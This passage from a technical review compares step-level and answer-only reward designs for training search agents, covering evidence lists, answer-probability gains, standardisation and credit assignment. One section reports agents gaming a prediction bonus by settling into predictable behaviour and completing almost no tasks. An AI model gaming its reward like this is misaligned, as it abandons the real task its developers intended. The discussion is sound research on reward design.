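The reward requires a complete list of correct answers and finds them by exact name matching, ignoring details such as capitalisation and punctuation. The Luzerne County list contains "Wilkes-Barre city", so a page that mentions only "Wilkes-Barre" gets no credit for that entry. Shi and colleagues argue that such misses do limited harm because they affect all attempts at a question similarly. Matching can also give too much credit, since a name may appear in the results for reasons unrelated to the question.

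### Lists of necessary evidence

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer questions about images. The agents can crop an image, search for similar ones and search the web. For each training question, a teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the agent's early attempts to write a list of necessary steps. Each step has a goal, a suitable tool and the information that the agent should extract. During training, a judge model checks whether each call serves one of these goals and whether the agent's reasoning immediately after the call contains the information.

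reward = 0.5 × (0.7 × facts obtained + 0.3 × goals pursued − 0.3 × calls outside the list − 0.1 × repeated goals) / number of goals

The film question might have three goals: the actor, the film and the director. An agent that meets each goal with one call earns 0.5. Crediting facts separately from goals matters because an agent can search for the right thing and ignore the result. When Long and colleagues rewarded only the pursuit of goals, with no penalty for repeats, the agent averaged 5.36 calls per question and its accuracy on search questions was 34.6%, compared with 59.4% under the full reward. In one case, the agent's first search returned the video game release date it needed, but it made eight more searches before giving the date.

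In samples of 300 attempts, the penalty for repeated goals reduced redundant calls from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%. Trying again can still be worthwhile. If a search for the director fails, another search incurs a penalty of 0.1 and earns 0.7 if it succeeds (before the scaling in the formula), so it is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one in seven.

The agent trained with the full reward made half as many calls as one trained on answers alone (1.55 against 3.11), with almost the same accuracy, though the answer-only agent had trained on about half as many questions. The final agent averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, against 68.3% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, another team's agent of the same size.

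The typical error is a list that leaves out a legitimate route to the answer. For 38% of the questions in the larger training set, the agent's early attempts had failed, so the teacher had to supply missing steps. Efficient searches can also lose credit, because the program matches each call to at most one goal. An agent that finds the actor, film and director in one search would score about 0.17, compared with 0.5 if it used three searches.

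A designer could also train a separate model to score individual calls, which would then need no reference data. Liang and colleagues say that one such system, SmartSearch, depends on a 32-billion-parameter teacher to train the scoring model. A learned scorer can in principle recognise a good check, but only if checks were marked as valuable in its training examples.

### What a confirming check earns

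Most of these measures give little or nothing to a call that confirms what the agent has already found. StepSearch gives no gain for a film database that also names Cameron unless it resembles a required document more closely than any earlier result did, and it penalizes the search if an old page reappears. Wang, Zheng and colleagues intended this, arguing that "repetitive confirmatory queries" waste calls and encourage false statements. *SPADER* gives nothing for finding an answer again. Checking the director after all three goals are met lowers Long and colleagues' reward by 0.017 if the check counts as a repeat and by 0.05 if it counts as a call outside the list.

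Long and colleagues prove that the best policy is to answer as soon as the last goal is met, but they assume that later calls can't make the answer more likely to be correct. This assumption rules out any benefit from verification. It is reasonable for the training program, which can compare the agent's information with the teacher's list. The agent doesn't have that list, so if it has read "James Cameron" on one page, it can't tell whether the goal is met or the page is wrong.

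A reward based on the probability of the correct answer gives checks more credit than it might seem to. Suppose the agent gives Cameron a probability of 0.7, is right 70% of the time, and can run a check that establishes the correct answer. If Cameron is correct, the check raises the log probability of the correct answer by log(1 / 0.7) = 0.36. If another name is correct and had the remaining 0.3, the check raises it by log(1 / 0.3) = 1.20. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61, and more than half of it comes from cases where the check exposes an error.

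This works because the reward depends on the probability of the correct answer, whichever answer that turns out to be. A reward for becoming more confident in the current answer would fail. In the same example, the probability of Cameron rises by 0.3 in 70% of cases and falls by 0.7 in the other 30%, so the average change is zero. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves more generally that if an agent updates its beliefs correctly, a check never reduces the expected loss from a fixed decision. An agent that values checks only by this reduction therefore never makes one if each check carries a penalty. A check is valuable because it can change the decision. Even a score that accounts for this can miss checks that are useful only together, such as consulting two sources that both disagree with the current answer when one alone would not be enough to change it.

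The adjustments to answer probability remove much of the credit for checks. The filter in *IG-Search* would set the 0.36 for a confirmation to zero. It did the same to the 0.13 gain from a search for the capital of France, which the agent made to verify a fact it already knew. IGPO subtracts the group's average gain and divides by the standard deviation. If the group's average were 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, the check in the example, with its average gain of 0.61, would score (0.61 − 0.8) / 0.6 = −0.32 before adding the reward for the final answer. Overconfidence reduces the credit further, because an agent that is already 95% sure of a correct name can gain at most 0.05 by confirming it.

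The searches of Liang and colleagues' agent fit this pattern. On questions that need only one fact, it averaged 1.3 searches, while the agent trained without the gain averaged 2.0. The first search had an average gain of 1.18 and the second only 0.24, which they take as a sign that the second was usually unnecessary verification. Accuracy on these questions went up even with fewer searches. But the agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where sources seldom contradict one another. Stopping after one source could lead to more errors on the open web.

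Other designs can reward confirmation directly. *ToE* (2026), a system for checking claims, rewards each step by how much it raises the estimated reliability of the evidence. A second source that agrees can earn credit, but a copied page might too if the network that estimates reliability scores it as independent. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) uses a separate reward for verification queries, which earn credit for making the correct next action more probable. A check that prevents a mistaken action can therefore score well, but the designer needs a reference action for each situation.

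### Choosing a measure

Open-ended questions are difficult for most of these methods, because a request for a report or a recommendation has no single correct answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Liang and colleagues suggest using the most common answer among the attempts when no reference answer is available, but if most attempts make the same mistake, the reward would favour evidence for that mistake. *InfoPO* instead credits a turn when the new information changes what the agent does next. However, the change may not be an improvement, and a check that leaves the agent's plan unchanged would again earn nothing.

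| Measure | Cost during training | Reference data | Open-ended questions | A check that confirms a known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels | High: a judge model reads every call | None for the labels | Usable | Counts as new within the verification budget and as redundant beyond it |
| Text overlap | Low: word comparisons only | The documents that hold the answer | Usable only if someone can choose the required documents | No gain, and a penalty if old results return |
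| Answer probability | Low: from under 0.02% to 6.4% more time per training step | The correct answer | Poorly suited without a single correct answer | A small gain if the agent was unsure, which later adjustments may cancel |
| Evidence goals | High: a teacher writes the goals and a judge reads every call | A list of necessary facts for each question | Usable if someone can list what a good answer needs | A small deduction |

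## Which part of a trajectory receives the credit

After measuring each tool call, a designer still has to choose which of the agent's tokens the measurement will reinforce, a choice called credit assignment. Singh and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to label each call separately, but their formula combines the labels into one number. The algorithm then gives the same advantage to every token the agent wrote in that attempt.

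### One number for every call

In the earlier worked example, a correct attempt with ten calls, two of them redundant, earned 0.9. What the agent learns about the two redundant calls depends on the other four attempts in the group:

| The other four attempts | Advantage of all ten calls |
|---|---|
| Four wrong (0.1 each) | +2.0 |
| One correct without redundant calls (1.1), three wrong (0.1 each) | +0.99 |
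| Four correct without redundant calls (1.1 each) | −2.0 |

The algorithm makes the redundant calls more likely in the first two groups and the eight useful calls less likely in the third. Some of these errors cancel over many groups, because redundant calls lower an attempt's reward and so are more common in attempts that do badly. The agent can therefore learn to avoid redundant calls, but only slowly.

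In a long search, many calls can receive the wrong credit. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts produced none of the evidence the question required, while 7.0% of the steps in wrong attempts did produce some. Giving every step the same credit based on the attempt's outcome reinforces the unproductive steps in correct attempts and discourages the productive ones in wrong attempts. They point out that adding a bonus for each useful step doesn't solve this, because the algorithm adds up the bonuses and spreads the total over every step. Their count probably understates the useful steps, since it includes only evidence that the agent later cites and credits only the step that first found it, so a search that confirms a fact counts as producing nothing.

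### How standardisation enlarges small bonuses

Dividing by the group's standard deviation creates a second problem, which the earlier table of five wrong attempts also shows. When every attempt fails, the division turns small differences in credit for tool use into large advantages. For example, if five wrong attempts score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.38 under the Fathom reward, the last gets an advantage of about +1.9. That is almost as much as the +2.0 given to a lone correct attempt that scores 1.1 against four wrong ones at 0.1.

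Making the bonuses smaller doesn't help. If the weights for searches and page queries fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the five scores would be 0.100, 0.102, 0.105, 0.110 and 0.128, but the advantages would not change. Huang and colleagues derive this result for any group with tied answer scores, and *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives it for groups in which every attempt gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. The weight matters when the answers differ in correctness. If one correct attempt scores 1.1 and the wrong ones score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, the wrong attempts get advantages between −0.61 and −0.35, so the bonuses make only a modest difference.

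The same cancellation applies to the novelty caps. Doubling both C_S and C_Q halves the credit for every new call. If every attempt in the group is wrong and none exceeded the old caps, the standard deviation also halves, so the update does not change. Doubling only C_S would give searches less weight relative to page queries.

Standardisation also enlarges labelling errors. Suppose five wrong attempts made equally good calls and should all score 0.20, but the judge model mislabels one new search as redundant. That attempt scores 0.15, so its advantage is −2.0, while each of the others gets +0.5. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were frequent but noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

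Singh and colleagues add a stored success to a group in which every attempt failed, if they have one, and this removes most of this enlargement. The full effect remains on questions the agent has never solved.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text game, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. In every run that kept both the bonus and the usual standardisation, the agent settled into behaviour whose results it could predict perfectly, used up all 50 steps and completed almost no tasks. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the bonus led to final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, compared with 49.5% without the bonus.

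When Wang subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, the agent with the bonus succeeded 51.6% of the time. An agent trained the same way without the bonus succeeded 52.6% of the time, so the bonus made little difference. Discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6%. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random numbers of similar spread, which the agent could not learn to increase. The agent did not collapse, but its success rate fell to 23.4%.

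The danger is smaller for an agent trained like Fathom-Search-4B. Wang's software compared up to 200 steps at once, which produced advantages of 5 to 9. With five whole attempts, no advantage can exceed 2.0. A web search is also more likely to help with the task than a correct prediction about an empty room. Still, removing the division is a simple remedy that would suit the Fathom reward. The wrong attempt that scored 0.38 would then get +0.19, the only successful attempt would get +0.80, and reducing the weights would again reduce the effect of the bonuses.

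### Crediting the query that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues compared whole-attempt credit with local credit, which goes to individual searches. In both versions, a search earns credit for the newly retrieved share of the evidence that a question requires. The whole-attempt version adds 0.25 times the total to the answer reward. The local version leaves the answer reward alone and compares each search with the searches that other attempts at the question made at the same point, second search with second search:

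search score = (gain of this search − mean gain at this point) / standard deviation

query advantage = answer advantage + 0.5 × search score × (length of tool call / length of query)

The extra credit applies only to the words of the query. The agent's reasoning and final answer receive only the ordinary answer advantage. The weight of 0.5 is applied after standardisation, which would otherwise cancel it, so halving the weight would halve the extra credit.

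Suppose only one of five attempts at the film question ends in a correct answer, and its second search repeats its first. In one of the wrong attempts, the second search finds the page on *Titanic*, a third of the required evidence. The other three second searches find nothing new. If a tool call is twice as long as its query, the second queries get these advantages:

| Second search | Answer advantage | Local credit | Total |
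|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, in the correct attempt | +1.79 | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| Finds *Titanic*, in a wrong attempt | −0.45 | +1.79 | +1.34 |
| Finds nothing new, in a wrong attempt | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.89 |

With local credit, the algorithm reinforces the useful search in the failed attempt instead of discouraging it. It still reinforces the redundant search in the successful attempt, though less strongly than the rest of that attempt. It would treat a search that checked DiCaprio's award in another source like the redundant one, reducing its credit whenever another attempt found new evidence at the same point.

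### Three signals, each paid in two ways

To measure evidence coverage, Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia. Each question comes with its subquestions, the passages that answer them, and a record of which subquestions depend on earlier answers. About four in five questions need two to four linked facts. All the agents started from Qwen3-4B, made five attempts at each question and could take at most four turns per attempt. The answer reward was F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer.

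They tested three signals. Coverage is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the required passages. Coverage with dependencies counts a subquestion only when the agent has also retrieved the evidence for the subquestions it depends on. Answer match checks only whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. The table gives the average F1 over 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. Training on the answer alone gave 51.25.

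| Signal | Credit to the whole attempt | Credit to the query | Credit to queries, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

When the whole attempt received the credit, the choice of signal hardly mattered, and the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. Local credit did better for every signal, and coverage gained the most. On questions that link several facts, coverage with local credit scored 51.07, compared with 46.26 for answer-only training. On single-fact questions, it scored 57.88, compared with 56.65 for answer-only training.

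In the shuffled runs, each search received the credit that another attempt's search had earned at the same point. The total credit stayed the same, so this tests whether the agent benefits from knowing which search found the evidence. Shuffling removed about two thirds of the gain from coverage, and with answer match it left the agent worse than it was with answer-only training. The test is milder than it sounds because many searches still receive the correct score. If one search in a group of five finds something, a shuffle gives the positive credit to the wrong search four times in five, but the other three searches still have the correct score.

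The researchers report only one result for each condition, and they used the seven benchmarks to guide development. The advantage of local credit is also less consistent on exact matches. Local credit scored slightly lower than whole-attempt credit with the dependency rule (41.41% versus 41.54%) but higher with plain coverage (42.63% versus 41.19%).

### Why the dependency rule changes the ranking

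Coverage with dependencies is the best of the three signals when the whole attempt gets the credit and the worst when the query gets it. One of Huang and colleagues' questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. An agent has to identify the monarch, Naratheinkha, then his father, Narathu, and then the dynasty. In one attempt, the first search returned passages that identified the monarch and gave Narathu's dynasty but did not establish that Narathu was the father. This search scores two thirds under plain coverage but one third under the dependency rule, because the link between the two facts is missing.

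If a later search finds the missing link, total coverage is 1 under both rules. Whole-attempt credit depends only on this total, so both rules give the attempt the same reward. Under local credit, the dependency rule gives the later search a credit of two thirds, half of it for the dynasty passage that the first search found. This moves credit away from the search that found the passage, as shuffling also does.

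This explanation is plausible, but the two rules rarely differ. In a sample of 7,680 training attempts, plain coverage was higher than coverage with dependencies at some point in 310, about 4%, and only 21 attempts had the delayed reward just described. So few cases are unlikely to have caused the whole gap of 1.38 points between the two rules under local credit. Under whole-attempt credit, the dependency rule leads by only 0.18 points, equivalent to about six more perfect answers among 3,197, and repeated runs could easily reverse that lead.

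### Better searches in almost the same number

Huang and colleagues tested two of the agents on 1,200 held-out questions, one trained with answer-only reward and the other with local credit for coverage. With local credit, the average share of required evidence that the agent retrieved rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. The number of questions with no required evidence retrieved fell from 616 to 551, and the number with all of it retrieved rose from 142 to 167. The agents made almost the same number of searches per question, 2.45 and 2.55. The reward therefore influenced what the agent searched for but had little effect on how often it searched, although the four-turn limit left little room for more searching.

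The agent did not clearly improve at using what it found. When the two agents had retrieved the same share of the evidence, their answers were of similar quality, though the comparison is rough because they reached each level of coverage on different questions. Still, this design gives local credit only to the query, so one would expect it to improve searching but not reading.

Coverage can also reward evidence that the answer doesn't need. One question asked where a historian of visual media had been a professor since 1966. Both agents found a passage that identified Robert Rosenstone and named the California Institute of Technology. The agent trained with local credit searched again and found a second passage naming the same institution, which raised its coverage from 0.5 to 1. The second search was in effect a check, and it would have earned credit in training only because the question's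 annotations happened to list the second passage as required.

### Where local credit is needed

The evidence is divided on whether step-level credit mainly helps in groups where every attempt fails, and so could be restricted to them. Huang and colleagues tried local credit only in groups with tied answer scores and then only in the other groups. With coverage, F1 was 52.07 when local credit was limited to tied groups, 54.02 when it was limited to the other groups, and 54.34 when it was used everywhere. Most of the benefit came from groups where the answer reward was already informative.

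*TSPO* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In a wrong attempt, the method gives credit to every turn up to the one in which the correct answer first appears in the search results, and none to later turns. In a correct attempt, every turn gets full credit. The algorithm then compares turns at the same position across attempts. The agent averaged 25.4% exact matches on four benchmarks without this credit, 29.5% with it in all groups of attempts, and 30.0% with it only in groups where every attempt was wrong. Credit in the all-wrong groups alone was therefore enough for the full gain. Restricting it to those groups probably made no difference, since 0.5 points is equivalent to about three questions on the smallest benchmark.

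The two studies' results may differ because their failed attempts differed. The search results contained the correct answer in 62% of the failed test attempts in Ma and colleagues' study, so there was often a good search to reward. In a sample of 332 tied groups from Huang and colleagues' training, only 63 groups had attempts that differed in coverage with dependencies. In each of the other groups, all the attempts had retrieved the same amount of the required evidence. Local credit can do little in an all-wrong group if none of the attempts searched better than the others.

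### Other ways to place the credit

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search once and then answer. The search earns a reward for a valid tool call and for results that contain the correct answer. The final answer earns a reward for correctness and format. In one version, the algorithm adds the rewards and applies the resulting advantage to both turns. In the other, it standardises the two rewards separately to get two advantages, then applies both to the search turn and only the answer's advantage to the answer turn.

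Separating the rewards raised exact matches from 33% to 50%. The searches improved much less, with results that contained the answer about 79% of the time, compared with 74% when the rewards were merged, so most of the improvement must have come from the answer turn. When the rewards are merged, a good search also reinforces whatever answer follows it, even a wrong one, and separating them removes this false credit.

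Other methods multiply the step credit by the advantage of the final answer. Xu and colleagues increase a positive advantage by up to 10% for a step that first found cited evidence, and shrink a negative one by up to 10%. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, score each newly found or newly cited name by how many links separate it from the answer. In the film question, *Titanic* is one link from James Cameron and scores 1/2, while DiCaprio is two links away and scores 1/4. Their algorithm compares the steps within an attempt and scales the result by the size of the answer advantage. Wang, Xi and colleagues favour the useful rounds of a successful attempt, and a setting controls how strongly.

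The table applies these rules to a successful attempt with two equally useful searches and one repeated search, and to a failed attempt with one useful search out of three. For illustration, it uses a sharpness of 1 in Wang, Xi and colleagues' rule and a step weight of 0.5 in Liu and colleagues' rule.

| Rule | Useful search, successful attempt | Repeat, successful attempt | Useful search, failed attempt |
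|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for the whole attempt | +2.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | +2.2 | +2.0 | −0.45 |
| Wang, Xi and colleagues | +2.53 | +0.93 | −0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | +2.71 | +1.0 | −0.25 |

None of these rules makes the agent learn to avoid a repeat in a successful attempt. They also give no credit when every attempt at a question gets the same answer reward, because they multiply the answer advantage, which is then zero. This protects training from enlarged bonuses, but the agent also learns nothing from questions it never solves.

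The gains are modest. Wang, Xi and colleagues' rule raised exact matches on 400 hard questions from 29.9% to 31.4% with an eight-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp and from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart. However, when they changed the 10% limit to 5% or 15%, accuracy on both tests fell below that of the agent without step credit. A 5% adjustment to some advantages seems too small to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these results, including the gains.

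Singh and colleagues could use any of these rules without extra labelling, because their judge, GPT-4.1, already labels every call. Local credit would act on the redundant calls themselves, but each labelling error would also have a larger effect on the call concerned. If the judge mislabelled a legitimate check as a redundant query, the agent would learn to avoid that check. Under the present reward, the same mistake slightly lowers the score of the whole attempt.

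## Step-level and answer-only rewards compared under equal conditions

Most of the evidence for step-level rewards comes from researchers who compared their own design with an answer-only agent they had also trained. Zhao, Ding and colleagues, who had no design of their own in the comparison, rebuilt four existing methods in one codebase, with the same questions and the same basic algorithm, GRPO. The answer-only method had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings.

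### Four methods, five settings

The study compares an answer-only reward, one step-level reward and two rules for credit assignment. The answer-only method, Search-R1, rewards an exact match with the reference answer. IGPO adds a step-level reward for each search that raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO work out credit for individual steps from final answers alone. GiGPO finds points in different attempts where the agent had nearly the same text in front of it, and compares how the attempts went from there. Tree-GRPO restarts attempts from partway through and compares the branches.

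Each agent trained in one pass over 9,000 questions that link several facts, with eight attempts per question and at most four rounds of tool calls, and was tested on 4,125 questions from five benchmarks. The starting models were Qwen3-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one tuned to follow instructions (Instruct) and one not (Base). The agents wrote tool calls either in the Hermes format, which uses JSON, or in Search-R1's simpler format, which puts the query between two tags. The Base model couldn't write JSON reliably and its training with the Hermes format failed, which leaves five of the six combinations of model and format.

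| Starting model and format | Search-R1 (answer-only) | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |
| Mean of the five | 44.4% | 44.4% | 38.7% | 42.6% |

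Search-R1 and GiGPO tied on average across the settings. IGPO came within 0.4 points of the lead on Qwen3-8B with Hermes but fell almost 16 points behind on the Base model, where its agent made exactly one search per question. Zhao and colleagues think the Base model uses the text in its context too poorly for its answer probabilities to be informative. The tool-call format mattered about as much as the method. Search-R1 lost 7.1 points on Qwen3-8B when the format changed from Hermes, which the model had already learned, to tags.

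They also repeated two of the settings with larger training batches. The answer-only method came first at all five batch sizes on Qwen3-8B with Hermes, but at only two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags. In the latter setting, Tree-GRPO led by 0.05 points with batches of 32 questions and came last with batches of 64.

The conditions were not perfectly equal, because the learning rate varied between methods to prevent training from collapsing. No configuration was run more than once. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiments, three runs with the same reward ended 3 to 5 points apart after the same length of training, a difference as large as most of the gaps in the table. The results therefore show no consistent advantage for step-level credit, but they don't establish that an answer-only reward is better.

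### Who writes the better next query

To see how training had changed the agents' searches, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B agents that used Hermes on 2,000 unused questions with annotated supporting documents. At each search, they gave the untrained model the same question and history and had it write the next query. In the film question, for example, the history might show that DiCaprio won the award, and the agent and the untrained model would each write a search for the 1997 film.

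They compared the documents that the two queries returned. Recall is the percentage of supporting documents found, and overlap is the percentage of results that an earlier search had already returned.

| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.73 | 40.00 | 43.62 | 42.55 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.23 | 49.58 | 43.09 | 39.76 |
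| Overlap, untrained model | 7.87 | 7.64 | 36.02 | 8.66 |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.20 | 10.48 | 40.15 | 26.51 |
| Correct answers | 63.98% | 63.50% | 66.08% | 59.50% |

Answer-only training made the searches less repetitive but less likely to find the required evidence. GiGPO's agent wrote much better queries than the untrained model but stopped sooner, so its accuracy was about the same as Search-R1's.

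The untrained model repeated results almost as often when it continued from the IGPO agent's histories, so training added only about 4 points to IGPO's overlap of 40.15. Most of the overlap probably comes from making a third search when little is left to find. Tree-GRPO changed the queries more, raising overlap by 18 points from the same histories.

The test cannot recognise a deliberate check. If an agent looks for a second source on the director of *Titanic* and the results include the first page again, the test counts this as overlap. IGPO's agent repeated itself most and also answered the most questions correctly in this sample, so some of its extra searches may have been useful. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the untrained model, which had to write a query even where it might have chosen to answer.

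### Where the habits come from

Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's short searches to discounting. The method multiplies the final reward by a factor below 1 for each step between a search and the end of the attempt. With a factor of 0.9, the first search in a successful attempt earns 0.9 if the answer comes next, but 0.9³ = 0.73 if two more searches come first. All attempts at a question start from the same text, so GiGPO compares their first searches. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, four with one search and four with three. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns 0.9 and 0.73 into step advantages of +1 and −1. The answer advantage is zero because every attempt succeeded, so the agent learns only to search less.

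This explanation fits the results well. GiGPO's agent averaged between 1.3 and 1.7 searches in every run with Qwen3-8B, across different batch sizes, call limits, formats and document collections.

They think IGPO pushes the agent to search too much because of how it rewards failed attempts. When the answer is wrong, the final reward is near zero, so the gains from individual searches dominate the update. An attempt that finds DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director still gets credit for both searches. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because IGPO's average number of searches fell from 2.99 to 1.47 under the same reward when the batch size rose from 32 to 64.

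Tree-GRPO neither discounts later rewards nor scores each search separately. This reportedly explains its moderate number of searches, but it doesn't explain the sharp rise in overlap. Search-R1 gives no credit for individual steps, so its search habits depend on which attempts happened to end in correct answers.

### Questions whose evidence was missing

These comparisons used a repaired document collection. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search-agent studies use lacked 295,331 of the supporting documents annotated in the three source datasets, so it was missing the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions.

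The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. On 831 of them every attempt was correct, so the groups were tied. The other 866 groups, almost a tenth of the training set, contained both right and wrong answers, and the algorithm reinforced whatever searches came before a lucky or remembered answer. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such groups.

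Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the collection and retrained all four agents. The last two columns of the table differ only in the training collection, since the agents in both were tested on the repaired one.

| Method | Old collection throughout | Old in training, repaired in testing | Repaired throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 36.9% | 44.1% | 47.2% |
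| IGPO | 36.4% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

Repairing the training collection raised the four methods' accuracy by 2.1 to 5.8 points. The best and worst methods ended 4.9 points apart, so for Search-R1 and IGPO the repair made more difference than the choice of method. With the old collection throughout, all four methods had nearly the same accuracy, and Search-R1 ranked third.

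A developer who can't repair the collection can drop the unanswerable questions instead. Agents trained on the remaining 5,679 questions scored at least 1.4 points higher than those trained on all 9,000 with the old collection. IGPO scored highest in this comparison with either training collection, leading by about one point with one and almost two with the other. So the ranking of methods depends on the training questions, even within one study.

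A step-level reward can't supply missing evidence either. The Fathom reward would still give a failed attempt credit for up to eight net new searches for a document that isn't there.

### Habits the agent starts with

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the agent already does at least occasionally. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the agent's initial behavior and kept the reward answer-only. They generated random plans of three to eight tool calls and asked a 32-billion-parameter model to follow them while answering questions. Putting a plan in the prompt raised the average number of calls only from 1.4 to 2.05, because the model usually ignored the plan. Adding a short cue at the start of each thought, such as a suggestion to open one of the pages found, raised the average to 4.36. Before reinforcement learning, they trained smaller models to imitate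 the attempts that produced correct answers.

Zeng and colleagues compared this start with ordinary examples and with no examples. The number of calls rose during reinforcement learning in all three cases, but the agents with the shallower starts never caught up in calls or accuracy. They conclude that reinforcement learning refines an agent's exploration habits but doesn't overcome a shallow start. Their plots cover only 80 training steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Leaving out the cues lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 41.1% on WebWalker and from 51.0% to 47.2% on GAIA, but raised it from 47.5% to 51.1% on the science questions of GPQA.

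A step-level reward might help more when an agent starts out searching little, but *SynPlanResearch-R1* doesn't test this. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) has some evidence from agents trained with limited resources. Tree-GRPO's agent stopped searching entirely and Search-R1's averaged half a search per question, while the agent trained with StepSearch, which rewards newly found evidence, searched once. The reward may have kept the agent searching, but it didn't lead to a deep search.

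Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar dependence without tools, in an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and a Llama model of the same size about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results, abandoned failed approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

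Llama caught up with Qwen when it was trained to imitate examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as examples with correct ones. Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning left Llama at 30–35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. When the examples showed all four behaviours, checking and backtracking increased during training while the other two declined.

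The result may not fully apply to search agents, because checking a sum is easier than checking a web page against an independent source. But it suggests that a developer who wants an agent to verify more often should first make sure that it sometimes verifies.

### Other things that set the number of searches

A limit on tool calls affects an agent's search habits in ways that are hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds. Tested under the same limits, the agents averaged 1.7, 4.0, 2.5 and 5.4 searches. Accuracy was highest with the limit of 4, at 49.5%, and was 43.3% with the limit of 32. The agent trained with a limit of 8 had settled on four searches. When the researchers cut its limit to 4 in testing, its accuracy fell from 44.3% to 21.0%, probably because it often had no round left to answer. Raising the limit only in testing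 never improved accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

Zeng and colleagues found that a tighter limit had the opposite effect. Lowering it from 8 calls to 6 reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 62.4% on questions that require linking facts and from 47.4% to 45.6% on WebWalker. Their agents had learned to make more calls, and some of their tests required reading websites. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave little room for deeper search to help.

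The quality of the search engine also affects how often an agent searches and how accurately it answers. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with different engines. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With a keyword engine, it searched more and more to make up for poor results. With the best engine, which matches passages by meaning, it searched moderately and averaged 43.0% exact matches, compared with 35.2% when it used the keyword engine.

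Even the training algorithm can nearly double the number of searches. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that on single-fact questions, an agent trained with PPO averaged 1.96 searches, while agents trained with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, averaged 1.03 and 1.02. All three agents' accuracies were within a point of each other.

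### Why the studies disagree

Other studies have found both gains and losses from step-level rewards. The table shows the difference in average score between step-level and answer-only training. Each study uses its own average, so the differences aren't directly comparable in size.

| Study | Step signal | What receives the credit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The correct answer appears in the results | The whole attempt, only if its answer is wrong | −4.9 to +0.3 |
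| Zhao and colleagues, IGPO | Rise in answer probability | Each turn | −15.8 to +0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Evidence coverage | The search query | +3.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | Judge labels | The whole attempt | +4.0 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* | Success of simulated continuations | The preferred next step | +13.2 |

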